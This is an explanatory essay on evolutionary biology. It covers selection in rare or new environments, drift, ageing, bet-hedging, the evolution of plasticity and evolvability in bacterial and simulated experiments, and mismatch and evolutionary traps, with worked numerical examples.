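In Via and Lande's model, any frequency above zero is enough in the end. If mating mixes the population, the genetic correlation is short of ±1, there is still variation to work on and flexibility has no cost, the average trait eventually reaches its optimum in every environment that occurs. For a rare one this can take extremely long. Under soft selection, the time in generations for the gap to shrink to about 37% of its size is roughly

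(w² + P)/(f·G·(1 − r²))

where P is the trait's total variance, G its genetic variance, r the genetic correlation between the two environments, and w the width of the bell curve by which fitness falls off around the optimum. In their illustrations w² is 200, P is 20 and G is 10. With no correlation, the time is 44 generations if the two environments are equally common and 2,200 if one of them makes up only 1%. With a correlation of 0.75, the 1% case takes about 5,000.

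A population's adaptation to a habitat can also worsen before it improves. Via and Lande simulated a population with 70% of its members in one habitat and 30% in another. When the genetic correlation was strongly negative, the population could not adapt to the rarer habitat until it was close to the optimum in the more common one.

Their calculation leaves out drift. Suppose a gene raises fitness by a fraction s, but only in individuals who meet some condition, and a fraction φ of individuals, chosen by chance in each generation, meet it. Carriers then have an average fitness of φ(1 + s) + (1 − φ) = 1 + φs, so selection acts on an advantage of φs. If s is 0.01 and one individual in a thousand meets the condition, φs is 0.00001.

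Fruit of Preterition's blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* puts the boundary between selection and drift at an advantage of about 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. When Nₑ is 10,000, that is about 0.0001. Another common convention, 1/(2Nₑ), gives 0.00005. The mutation's advantage is below both thresholds.

Neither boundary is sharp, and the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to everyone shows what they mean in practice. In a simple model of a species with two copies of each gene, this chance is

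(1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−4Nₑs))

with s as the advantage that each copy gives. For a mutation that always has its effect, an advantage of 0.01 gives a chance of about 1 in 50. Replace s with φs and the chance is about 1 in 16,500. A mutation with no effect at all has a chance of 1 in 20,000, and one that does equal harm in the same rare condition has a chance of about 1 in 24,600. So selection still favours the helpful mutation over the harmful one, but only by about three to two.

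Mutation can also undo what selection has built. If mutation breaks one in 100,000 copies of a useful gene each generation, and a working copy raises fitness by only one part in 100,000, mutation is as strong as the selection against broken copies. Even a huge population could then lose the gene, although the condition it helps with still occurs.

Selection can act on a rare condition if the condition is severe enough. If the same one-in-a-thousand condition kills everybody without the gene, carriers have an advantage of about 0.001, ten times the higher of the two boundaries. Selection can therefore maintain a defence against a rare poison, even though chance largely determines the response to a rare nuisance.

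### Ageing

Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *Phenotypic plasticity made simple but not too simple*, treats age as an internal environment to which a reaction norm can apply. Old age is an environment that few individuals reach in a dangerous world, and those who do have already had most of their offspring. These two facts are the basis of the standard evolutionary explanation of ageing.

A hypothetical bird breeds every year from the age of one, raises the same number of young each time, and has a 20% chance of dying by accident each year at any age. In a population of constant size, the share of its expected lifetime reproduction that comes at age x or later is 0.8^(x−1). A mutation that kills its carriers on their second birthday therefore reduces their expected offspring by 80%, while one that kills them on their tenth birthday reduces it by 13%, and on their twentieth by only 1.4%. The birds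 in this example do not yet age, but selection for survival is already weaker at twenty than at two, in the sense that survival's covariance with reproduction is much smaller.

Mutations that are harmful late in life can therefore accumulate. Selection can even favour them if the same gene helps earlier in life. Suppose the mutation that kills at twenty also raises the number of young in every earlier year by 2%. Carriers then have 1.02 × 0.986, or about 1.005, times as many offspring as other birds, so the mutation spreads, and death at twenty spreads with it as a correlated response to selection on fertility in younger birds.

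After an animal has its last offspring, its health no longer directly affects its own reproduction, but may still affect its inclusive fitness. A woman past menopause can increase her inclusive fitness by helping her daughter raise more children, and some biologists think this is why women live so long after menopause. If they are right, selection on women's health at sixty was stronger than their own births alone would suggest.

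### What a new environment reveals

On the island, the genetic variance of foraging is 0.5 at 20 °C. At freezing it would be 2.1, more than four times as large, even though no gene would have changed. Cryptic genetic variation consists of heritable differences that have little or no effect in the usual conditions but show up in others.

Selection on foraging at 20 °C has been able to act on only about 9% of the genetic variance in foraging at 0 °C, because the squared genetic correlation between the two is 0.3²/(0.5 × 2.1), or about 0.09. The other 91% comes from genetic differences that have not affected how the mice behave on any night they have lived through. For 15 °C, the squared correlation is 0.6, so selection could not act on 40% of the variance. Selection for a steady optimum tends to remove the variation it can act on, while mutation keeps adding to the rest.

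Whether it helps when this variation appears depends mainly on how far the average response is from the one that the new environment requires. Via and Lande give mean fitness around an optimum as

W̄ = √(w²/(w² + P))·exp(−d²/(2(w² + P)))

where d is the distance between the average trait and the optimum. Keep their w² of 200, and suppose that a new environment increases the trait's variance, P, from 20 to 120. If the average happens to be exactly right, mean fitness falls from 0.95 to 0.79, because more individuals miss the optimum. If the average is 40 units away, mean fitness rises from 0.025 to 0.065, because a few individuals now come close. The break-even distance is about 16 units.

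Hidden variation is thus a burden to a population whose typical response to the new environment happens to be nearly right, but it may save one whose typical response is badly wrong. The survivors can then pass on any heritable difference that saved them, and selection in the new environment begins. Earlier generations did not keep the variation for that purpose, and much of it was there because it made no difference to them.

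These figures rely on the straight lines in the mouse example, and real development may not follow them. Draghi and Whitlock (2012) criticise the statistical approach of models like Via and Lande's on this point, arguing that predicting how much variation appears outside the range of a population's recent environments requires models of how genes and development produce the trait. Their criticism does not change the zero in the selection gradient, but it does mean that these statistical models cannot predict how large or how harmful the revealed differences will be in a real species.

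### How new is a new environment?

One objection is that no environment is wholly new. A city has light, gravity, food, rivals and children, as every human environment has had. Conversely, if one defines environments narrowly enough, none ever recurs, since no two nights have exactly the same temperature. The formula would then imply that selection has never prepared any animal for anything.

The covariance G(e*, e) shows that novelty is a matter of degree, which depends on how far the genes that matter in the new conditions have already affected reproduction in the old ones. Foraging at 20.1 °C has a genetic correlation of almost +1 with foraging at 20 °C, so selection at one temperature is in effect selection at the other. The correlation with foraging at 20 °C falls to about 0.77 at 15 °C and about −0.29 at 0 °C.

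A population may also do very well in conditions it has never met. If the mice have summers at 20 °C and winters at 10 °C, selection acts on two points of each straight line relating foraging time to temperature. Those two points fix the whole line, including its value at 0 °C. If the best foraging time also changes in a straight line with temperature, the mice will forage at about the right time on their first freezing night, and an observer might think they had been prepared for it. If the trend in the best time reverses below 5 °C, the same history will have given them the wrong response. Evolved rules can work in new conditions, but selection has acted only on their effects in conditions the population has already met.

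A high correlation helps only if the same response is also beneficial in the new environment. Via and Lande consider an insect that is well adapted to one plant when people introduce another. If the same genes control its response to both, it will treat the new plant like the old one, which will work well or badly at first depending on the new plant's chemistry. Similarly, artificial sweeteners activate the same taste receptors as sugar, so a person who likes sugar will probably like them at the first sip, although they supply almost none of the energy that once made sweetness worth seeking.

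## When evolution appears to anticipate

Some of a desert plant's seeds stay dormant in the soil through a wet spring and survive the drought that kills the seedlings. In a laboratory in Germany, bacteria evolved a gene that mutates back and forth between the two forms their environment alternately required. Such cases look like preparation for future events, which makes them the strongest apparent counterexamples to the claim that selection has no foresight.

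### Bet-hedging

Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and an annual plant has two heritable types, A and B. The table uses invented numbers to show how many offspring each type leaves. The third row shows a genotype that makes a third of its seeds like A and the rest like B.

| Type | Good year | Bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
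| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Mixed | 2.33 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 1.31 |

B outgrows A over time, even though A has a much higher arithmetic mean, because each year's plants are the offspring of the last year's, so growth multiplies. Over one good year and one bad year, A's numbers change by a factor of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and B's by 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.5. The geometric mean is the steady yearly factor that would give the same result, which for two years is the square root of the two yearly factors' product. After ten good and ten bad years, in any order, 1,000 plants of type A would shrink to about 107, while 1,000 of type B would grow to nearly 58,000.

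*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines bet-hedging as a strategy that raises a genotype's geometric mean fitness while lowering its arithmetic mean. Genotype B does this by playing safe in every individual, while the mixed genotype spreads the risk over different kinds of seed and outperforms both A and B.

Real plants spread their risk over time. A plant whose seeds all germinate after the same rain loses all its seedlings if a dry spell follows. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes delayed germination as the classic example of bet-hedging, with clear evidence from that desert's annual plants.

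The model in *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* shows how misleading the arithmetic mean can be. Seeds that germinate early do well if the growing season starts early and die if it starts late. If early germination doubles a plant's output and nine seasons in ten start early, always germinating early gives an average output of 1.8, compared with 1 for always waiting. But without a reserve of dormant seeds, the first late season wipes out the plants that always germinate early. In the model, the more seeds stay dormant, the larger the share of the rest that should germinate early.

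B's victory over A looks far-sighted only in retrospect. If the two types start out equal in number, a good year raises A's share from 50% to 73%, and a bad year then lowers it to 35%. Both changes follow the ordinary rule, using that year's fitnesses, so a good year favours A even if the next year will be terrible. If the first ten years all happened to be good, A would outnumber B by about 18,000 to one, and a small population might lose B altogether just before the bad years in which B does better.

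Luck also matters in small populations. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* cites a result for populations of about a hundred, in which the type with the higher geometric mean can be less likely than the other to take over if the means differ by only about 0.01. The geometric mean summarises the effect of many seasons on a large population and does not influence what happens in any one season.

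### Flexible organisms

Bet-hedging is suited to changes that organisms can't detect in advance. When a reliable cue precedes the change, an organism can do better by responding to the cue, which biologists call phenotypic plasticity. For example, a tree that stops growing as the days shorten is ready for frosts that are still weeks away. Short days came before frost in its ancestors' lives, so trees that responded to them left more offspring. Because the tree responds to day length, it will stop growing even in a year without frost.

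Plasticity is harder to explain if the environment changes only between generations. Each individual then lives in one environment, so being able to cope with others doesn't help it, and selection should act against flexibility if it lowers fitness at all. Rago and colleagues simulated 1,000 asexual individuals under these conditions, each with a straight-line reaction norm defined by a height and a slope. Each of the ten environments had its own cue and its own best trait value, and one sloping line would have suited all ten. But the simulation reduced every individual's fitness in proportion to its slope.

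When the environment changed about every 4,000 generations, the population moved towards the new best trait after each change, partly by becoming more flexible, and then lost the flexibility while keeping the trait. When the environment changed every generation, the population settled on the line that suited all ten environments, even though flexibility reduced fitness.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. The loss of fitness is the squared distance from the best trait, plus a tenth of the slope. The cue and the best trait are both 2, and the population starts with a flat line at 0. A mutation that raises the slope by 0.1 moves the trait by 0.2, which reduces the squared distance from 4 to 3.24 and adds only 0.01 to the loss for slope. Once the trait is right, a mutation that lowers the slope by 0.1 and raises the line to keep the trait at 2 gains only that 0.01. Selection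 therefore increases the slope quickly but reduces it slowly. If the environment changes soon enough, selection in the next one starts from a slope that is already partly right.

The paper's title describes this plasticity as "selected against", which is true once the population has reached the best trait. But whenever selection increased the slope, individuals with steeper lines were leaving more offspring at the time, so the increase did not depend on any future benefit.

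A rival explanation is lineage selection, in which families compete over many generations and the flexible ones outlast the others. Rago and colleagues ruled it out for their model by allowing only one genotype at a time and replacing it when a mutant was fitter in the current environment. Flexibility still evolved when the environment changed every generation. In the full population, it also evolved under slow change once they made the typical mutation a hundred times smaller, because the population no longer had time to lose its slope between changes.

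The simulation may exaggerate the difficulty. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that biologists have rarely found that plasticity itself reduces fitness in real organisms, though unreliable cues could have a similar effect.

Lineages can also adapt to a recurring change by mutating again each time. In the simulations of *Evolution of evolvability and phenotypic plasticity in virtual cells*, when the environment changed once per 1,000 generations, the only lineages to evolve were those that adapted to each change by mutation. With more frequent change, more lineages evolved to regulate themselves without mutation, and at the highest frequencies none relied on mutation. Some lineages moved from mutation to regulation during a run, but none went the other way.

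### Bacteria with a switch

Barnett, Meister and Rainey's *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (February 2025) reported that a three-year experiment had produced a lineage that mutated readily into the form it would need next. Such a lineage seems to contradict the claim that mutation is blind.

One experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that can take two forms in an unshaken vial. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat at the surface. The mat creates conditions in which mutants that make no cellulose do well. When those mutants grow alone, they use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favors new mutants that can build a mat at the surface again.

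Each lineage had to make this switch repeatedly. The experimenters let mat-builders grow for six days, spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of the other form. If they found any, they used a single colony to start the next vial, which had three days to produce mat-builders. Because every vial started from one colony, each switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to switch, they counted it as extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. They ran four of these competitions, which they call metapopulations, with eight lineages in each.

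One metapopulation died out at the 48th switch. In two others, a lineage with a broken DNA-repair gene took over, and its mutation rate was 300 to 350 times higher across the whole genome. The fourth completed 80 switches with no rise in its overall mutation rate, and by the end all its members descended from one lineage.

To find out how the fourth managed this, Barnett and Meister's team traced 548 mutations in 84 genes. The early mutations hit many genes, but a single regulatory gene came to account for 306 of the 520 successful switches. In 186 of those, the bacteria gained or lost copies of a seven-letter stretch of DNA, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene.

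Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything that comes after them. This disables the gene, and the cell starts to make cellulose. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and the cell stops making cellulose. Such repeats change length easily, because a strand of DNA can come loose during copying and reattach one repeat too early or too late. This happens more often when there are more copies. Compared with the ancestor, the rate of such errors in this gene was several hundred times higher in a strain with one extra copy and about 10,000 times higher in a strain with five.

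As switching through the repeat became common, the share of lineages going extinct at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. A lineage's chance of surviving ten switches in a row is about 5% at a constant extinction rate of 26% and about 35% at a constant rate of 10%.

The unstable repeat evolved without foresight. Its regulatory gene had mutated 24 times by the time the last common ancestor of the final lineages appeared, and each mutation had caused a switch that helped the cells at the time. Some of these mutations weakened the gene's protein, and others compensated by increasing the gene's transcription, eventually to 30 times the level in the original bacteria. Heavy transcription also makes slips in copying more likely, so the gene first became error-prone as a side effect. Lineages then differed in how easily they could switch, and those that switched easily replaced those that failed.

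In a further experiment, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a strain with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, which also removed most of their instability, and all of these failed the next day. The lineages that lasted had made the first switch by gaining copies. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had sixteen. Both routes had worked equally well on the first day, and selection that day did not prevent most lineages from taking the one that killed them on the second.

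The Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025), a press release about the experiment, describes the results as a challenge to "the long-held view that evolution operates without foresight". The paper itself takes nearly the opposite position, calling natural selection a blind process and explaining that a history of repeated encounters with the same conditions "dispels any mystery of foresight". Rainey is more careful in his comment than the rest of the press release, speaking only of what appears to be foresight.

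The paper is right, because the repeat grows and shrinks all the time, whatever the next vial will require. If the experimenters had planned to put an antibiotic in the next vial, the gene would have kept switching cellulose production on and off at the same rate, though this would not have helped. As in the experiments of 1943 and 1952, the mutations arise independently of the need for them.

The experiment does refute the stronger claim that mutation can never be biased towards useful changes. Mutation in these bacteria is biased that way because selection among lineages built up the bias over dozens of earlier switches. The Price equation also covers this process if one counts lineages instead of cells. The trait is the ease of switching, and it covaried with how many descendant lineages each lineage left.

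Such strict selection among lineages is probably rare in nature, and Barnett and colleagues describe their selection regime as contrived. But they think something close to it happens to disease-causing bacteria, which must keep changing their surfaces to escape the immune system and often start new populations from small groups. Many of these bacteria have similar repeats in the genes involved.

### Old environments and new ones

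If an evolved readiness to change were foresight, it should also help in environments a lineage has never faced. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues tested this in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), using small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Programs that perform rewarded logical tasks run faster and so copy themselves sooner.

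For about 30,000 generations, the experimenters alternated between two environments, each of which penalised the tasks that the other rewarded. They then took the most common program from each population and made every possible change to one or two of its instructions, producing more than three million mutants per program. They counted how many of these mutants were perfectly suited to the other environment.

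| How the environment had changed | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Alternated about every 30 generations | about 45,800 |
| Alternated about every 300 generations | about 4,600 |
| Changed at random about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Stayed the same | 1 or none |

When the environment changed regularly and at the right speed, the programs evolved so that many of their possible mutations were useful. Random change at the same speed did not have this effect because there was no pattern to retain.

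Kumawat and colleagues next moved the programs into an environment with 127 new tasks. There, the stock of useful mutants made no detectable difference to how fast the programs adapted. A higher mutation rate did help. It had evolved in separate runs where the rate could change. Programs from those runs in which the environment alternated regularly learned about 42 of the new tasks, against 30 for their ancestor. When the researchers transplanted the evolved mutation rates into programs from the first set of runs, the difference in performance carried over.

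A higher mutation rate produces more changes of every sort, including harmful ones. It speeds up the search for useful changes but contains no information about which ones will be useful. The programs reproduce without sex and cannot sense their surroundings, so the figures may not apply to animals, but the contrast between old and new environments is clear.

A population may not get better at adapting to an environment even if that environment recurs. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) noted in *The variability of evolvability* that most earlier studies had used a single pair of environments. They simulated 105 pairs. Each simulated organism was a row of cells with a network of genes that controlled one another. Its fitness depended on how closely the pattern it developed matched a target, which alternated between two patterns.

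They looked closely at fifteen of the pairs. In two, a growing proportion of offspring were fitter than their parents just after a change, as would be expected if evolvability had increased. In two others, the organisms became plastic and developed whichever pattern suited the starting cue. In many simulations, evolvability did not increase by any of their measures.

Adapting to one environment sometimes made it harder to adapt to the other. In one pair of environments, the best networks for the first target were in a region where almost no mutation affected fitness on the second, and the populations would have done better starting again from random networks. Petak and colleagues write that evolution in the first environment had "deceived" the population. A planner who knew the second target could have looked for a different solution to the first, but selection depended only on fitness for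 the current target.

### Generalising from the past

Some simulated populations nevertheless do well on goals they have never met. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved small logic circuits that turn four true-or-false inputs into one output. One goal was to output "true" if the first two inputs differed or the last two did. Another replaced one of these tests with a test for whether the two inputs were the same. Some populations had a goal that changed every 20 generations but always consisted of parts like these, while others had a constant goal.

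Within a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could usually meet a returning goal after one or two mutations. They also adapted faster to new goals that combined familiar parts in new ways. When the experimenters mixed the two kinds of population and set such a goal, descendants of the circuits with a varied history took over in about 75% of runs. They still took over in about 70% when one part of the goal was entirely new. In parallel simulations of folding RNA molecules, a varied history helped with new combinations but not with new parts.

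When the goals were chosen at random, the advantage disappeared, and each side took over about equally often. The varied history had prepared the circuits only for goals that divided into parts the same way the earlier goals had.

The ability was also easy to lose. Parter and colleagues kept the goal constant for populations that had evolved it, with slight selection for smaller circuits, and the ability largely disappeared within a few tens of generations. It would have been useful if the goals had changed again, but that possibility had no effect on which circuits reproduced.

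*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) explains results like these by comparing evolution with machine learning. A program that learns from examples can overfit, matching their accidental details so closely that it does worse on new cases. It can also underfit, missing even the patterns that the examples share.

Their simulated organisms looked like insects with four features, such as antennae and forewings, each with two useful states. The researchers combined these into a family of eight body patterns and selected for only three of them, one after another in a repeating cycle. Then they kept the evolved connections between genes, set the genes' starting levels at random and recorded which bodies developed.

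The patterns the organisms could produce depended heavily on how often the favoured pattern changed. When it changed every two generations, they evolved a single compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed every four million generations, they could produce only the first pattern. At intermediate speeds they produced all three, and occasionally three more members of the family that selection had never favoured, but they did not produce the whole family at any speed.

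At first, the organisms became better at producing both the three selected patterns and the unselected ones. Later, they kept getting better at the three selected patterns but got worse at the rest, as an overfitted program does.

Kouvaris and colleagues then tried the biological counterparts of three remedies from machine learning. Random noise in the selected pattern helped a little, mainly by delaying the overfitting. A fitness penalty that fell mostly on strong connections between genes helped about as much and stopped the decline. A penalty that left the organisms with fewer connections worked best and let them produce all eight patterns.

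To see why fewer connections help, suppose antennae and forewings happen to occur together in most of the selected patterns. A connection between them gives a small advantage, but organisms with it will seldom produce one feature without the other. The parts of a single forewing, by contrast, belong together in every pattern, so the connections among them are always useful. A modest penalty on every connection removes those between features and leaves those within them. A penalty that is too low leaves the coincidental connections in place, while one that is too high prevents the organisms from retaining anything from the past.

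The remedy also depends on what the environments are like. If forewings really were useless without antennae, removing the connection would be a loss.

The simulation kept a mutation only if it increased fitness in the current environment, after a penalty for connections, so no mutation spread because of its future value. There was only one genotype at a time, so lineages could not compete. Organisms with few connections did well on the five unselected patterns because the researchers had built all eight patterns from the same parts. Kouvaris and colleagues point out that learning programs can also make useful predictions without seeing into the future.

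This kind of success fits the account of correlated responses, because the genes that shape a forewing in an unseen pattern had already affected fitness in the patterns the population had met. Something similar may happen in real bacteria. Barnett and colleagues suggest that several unstable genes together could help a lineage in new situations, even though each evolved in response to a particular recurring one. Ten genes that each switch between two states allow 1,024 combinations, and a lineage may have met very few of them.

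### Noise and the long run

There is also a heuristic argument that random noise can make selection effectively far-sighted. Drift outweighs selection when a trait's effect on fitness is smaller than about 1/Nₑ. A trait with a small immediate cost and a large delayed benefit may therefore persist in a small population until the benefit arrives, whereas efficient selection would have removed it.

Suppose groups of animals live either in a valley, where each animal leaves two offspring, or on a hill, where each leaves 1.1. Once a century, on average, a flood kills everything in the valley. A mutation that sends hill animals to the valley is an advantage almost every year. But a group that stays in the valley has only a 37% chance of avoiding a flood for 100 years, and less than a 1% chance of avoiding one for 500. The groups that remain after many centuries will mostly be those in which such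 mutations seldom arise or spread. It will look to an observer as if evolution had kept them out of the valley because of the floods.

Chance can spread a slightly harmful mutation through a small population. The formula for the spread of a new mutation shows how much population size matters. With an effective population of 1,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.0001 has about a 1 in 2,460 chance of spreading to everyone, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a mutation with no effect. In a population of 100,000, its chance is practically zero. A trait that a small population acquires this way can later save it.

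But an equally harmful mutation with no later benefit has the same chance, 1 in 2,460. Noise weakens selection against harmful mutations in general, without favouring those that will later help. The useful mutation gains an advantage only after the flood, or whatever else it protects against, has come. If groups without it then die out, that is lineage selection, which depends on floods that have already happened.

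The argument is right that short-term selection doesn't always remove traits whose benefits come late. Rago and colleagues found a related effect, in which smaller mutations kept their population from losing its plasticity. But "far-sighted" is a misleading word for this, because inefficient selection also preserves many traits that will never be useful.

### A test for foresight

We can test for foresight by changing only the evidence about what is coming, keeping a population's history of births and deaths the same, and seeing whether the outcome changes. The plant breeder who kept her salt-tolerant strain because of a flood forecast might have thrown it away if the forecast had been for dry weather, even with identical harvests. Changing the schedule of future vials in Barnett's laboratory would not have affected how the bacteria mutated or reproduced before they reached those vials.

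Forecasters also have only the past to go on, but they can use information that selection cannot. The breeder can consult a barometer or a report from another country, even though neither has ever affected how many seeds her plants leave. She can also compare two plans before any plant has died. Selection responds only to differences in reproduction that have already occurred, whether among individuals or among lineages.

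The tree that stops growing in autumn is a less obvious case, because something inside it does respond to evidence that winter is coming. Some philosophers might call that a representation of the future. But the tree is responding, not selection, and the response evolved because it helped the tree's ancestors survive earlier winters. Selection also needed no foresight to produce human beings, who can plan for events that have never happened.

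According to the third step of the argument, organisms that seem to prepare for the future are adapted to past conditions that recurred. The simulations of generalisation call for a small amendment. Perhaps only the parts of those conditions recurred, in changing combinations, and an organism can then do well in an entirely new combination. Whether the next environment will be made of the same parts has no effect on selection until that environment arrives.

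## The ancestral environment, mismatch and the speed of adaptation

Each adaptation depends on particular past conditions and may stop working if those conditions change. The colour of a peppered moth's wings, for example, evolved in response to how easily birds could see the moths on tree trunks, not to other long-standing features of their habitat, such as the depth of local ponds.

### A composite of past conditions

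The British psychiatrist John Bowlby named such conditions the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in 1969. Popular accounts often treat this environment as a specific place, the African savannah of the Pleistocene, where small bands hunted and gathered until farming began about 10,000 years ago.

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) define the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the past conditions that interacted with a given adaptation, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness. On this definition, it is not a place, a habitat or a period.

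The weighting can make a rare event count for more than a common one. Suppose a bird with a badly built nest loses an average of 0.01 chicks on each rainy night and two chicks on each night a snake comes. If rain falls on 60% of nights and a snake comes on 1%, the bird loses an average of 0.006 chicks per night to rain and 0.02 to snakes. Snakes then count more than three times as much as rain in the ancestral environment of nest-building.

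A composite can also include a lot of variety. In one illustration from Tooby and Cosmides, shrikes are 17.6% more likely to catch a kangaroo rat under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, but only in the first 60 days after the winter solstice and if the rat ranges as adult males do. The composite for the human eye differs from the one for language because the two evolved at different times and depend on different things. Tooby and Cosmides still use "Pleistocene" as shorthand for humans because they think nearly all modern human adaptations had taken their present form by the end of that period. One exception they mention is the ability of some adults to digest milk.

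In 1998 the anthropologist William Irons proposed the term "adaptively relevant environment", which sounds less like a single place. Cofnas (2016) notes that biologists speak of mismatch when an environment differs in some essential way from the ancestral one, but that nobody has yet defined which differences are essential. Treating the ancestral environment as a composite helps with this, because a difference is essential only if it involves something the adaptation in question depends on.

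Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as an example. People tend to lose sexual interest in those they grew up with from early childhood. Among hunter-gatherers these were mostly brothers and sisters, so growing up together was a good sign of kinship. On Israeli kibbutzim, caregivers raised unrelated children together in small groups, and as adults these people showed little sexual interest in one another. The kibbutz differed from a foraging camp in many ways, but only the difference in who grew up together mattered here.

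Tooby and Cosmides argue that no present benefit is needed to explain why people avoid nursery companions as sexual partners. The avoidance evolved because it reduced inbreeding in the past, and its present effects, good or bad, don't explain why it exists. A researcher who assumed that behaviour maximises fitness in its present setting would look for a present benefit, and could probably invent one.

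### What counts as mismatch

Mismatch is a loss of fitness caused by an adaptation operating in conditions unlike those that shaped it. Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, explain that a claim of mismatch has to identify a trait, the environment in which it evolved and the one where it now does harm. They also use the word more broadly, for harm to well-being and for traits that were never adaptive. The argument about human motives depends on the narrower meaning, because it concerns desires that once helped people reproduce.

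Birds on remote islands are often unafraid of mammals, and many die when people bring in cats or rats. Their fearlessness may have been an adaptation, because birds that didn't waste time fleeing could feed more. Or fear may have decayed through mutation when there were no predators to select for it, as eyesight does in cave animals. Only the first explanation makes their fearlessness a mismatch in the narrow sense.

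A trade-off has drawbacks even in the environment that shaped it. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against it, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. In a country without malaria, the gene still causes the disease but no longer protects anyone, so there it is a mismatch.

Bad luck can also look like mismatch. Lloyd and colleagues describe insects that try to lay their eggs in ponds without fish but sometimes choose a pond with fish, which eat the larvae. For those larvae the result is as bad as any mismatch. But if ponds with fish have always been as common as they are now, they are part of the species' ancestral environment, and selection has already acted on the losses they cause.

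Disease is a wider category than mismatch. Atherosclerosis, the hardening of the arteries, might come from an infection, from ageing, from a side effect of something useful, or from a modern diet acting on a body adapted to a different one, and only the last of these is mismatch. A researcher could test for it by checking whether people who still eat roughly as their ancestors did have healthier arteries. Even a positive result would not show a loss of fitness in the strict sense if the disease mostly kills people after they have finished raising children.

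Flexible organisms can be mismatched too. During the Second World War, a seven-month famine struck the German-occupied Netherlands. Lloyd and colleagues report that children whose mothers were pregnant at the time developed a metabolism suited to scarcity, then had eating and metabolic disorders when food became plentiful. They argue that food supply early in life had been a good guide to food supply later on, so it made sense for a fetus to adjust to it. The famine was too short for that guide to be reliable.

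### Evolutionary traps

Such claims are easier to test in animals. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle tried to mate with beer bottles. They suggested that the bottles' colour and the light reflected off small bumps in the glass resembled a female's pitted back. According to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, the males did not stop until someone removed them, though some fell off with heat exhaustion, and ants attacked one while he was on the bottle.

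This was a two-page note, and its explanation of what attracted the males was only a suggestion. In 2010, Gábor Horváth and colleagues tested a similar idea by experiment, as Lloyd and colleagues describe. Insects that lay their eggs in water find it partly by the polarised light reflected from its surface. Solar panels also reflect polarised light, and several species preferred them to water and laid eggs on them, where the eggs could not survive.

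The experimenters then added white borders that did not polarise light, which made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. The insects and their genes were the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour must have come from the change in the cue.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, give a general account of such cases. When people suddenly change an environment, a cue that an animal relies on may no longer lead to good outcomes, but the animal still responds to it as before. This is an evolutionary trap, and it can involve any decision, including the choice of a mate. If the decision is a choice of habitat, the trap is called an ecological trap.

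Insects that follow polarised light may leave fewer offspring than they used to and still leave more than those that ignore it. Suppose a female that follows the light leaves 10 offspring if it leads her to water and none if it leads her to a panel, while one that ignores it always leaves 3 (the numbers are invented).

| Share of shiny surfaces that are panels | Offspring of females that follow the light | Offspring of females that ignore it |
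|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |

When half the surfaces are panels, females that follow the light lose half their fitness, but selection still favours following it. The response would therefore persist, although a mutation that helped females tell panels from water would spread. Selection turns against the response only when more than 70% of the surfaces are panels. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve the term "evolutionary trap" for the most severe cases, in which the cues that once went with the best outcome now go with the worst, and animals may even prefer the worst option.

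Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that an ecological trap can cause extinction if the population becomes too small before it adapts. The model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) suggests that extinction is more likely when existing habitat deteriorates than when people add new, deceptive habitat, and that rapid evolution could save many populations.

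### How fast an average can follow

The formula for mean fitness around an optimum, used earlier for hidden variation, also shows how far a population will fall behind. When the average trait is a distance d from the optimum, the slope of ln W̄, which is the selection gradient, is d/(w² + P). Here w is again the width of the bell curve by which fitness falls off, and P is the trait's total variance. Multiplying by the genetic variance, G, gives the distance that the average moves towards the optimum in one generation:

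Δz̄ = G·d/(w² + P)

Measuring the trait in standard deviations makes P equal to 1. If w² is 19 and G is 0.5, the population closes 0.5/(19 + 1), or 2.5%, of the gap in each generation. If the optimum jumps once and then stays put, half the gap remains after about 27 generations, because 0.975²⁷ is about 0.5.

Now suppose the optimum moves by k in every generation. The population at first falls behind, but a wider gap also means stronger selection. The gap stops growing when the average moves as far in a generation as the optimum does, so that G·d/(w² + P) = k. The steady lag is therefore

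d = k(w² + P)/G

If the optimum moves by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, the lag is 0.4 standard deviations and mean fitness is 0.4% lower than it would be with no lag. If the optimum moves by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, the lag is 4 standard deviations and mean fitness is 33% lower.

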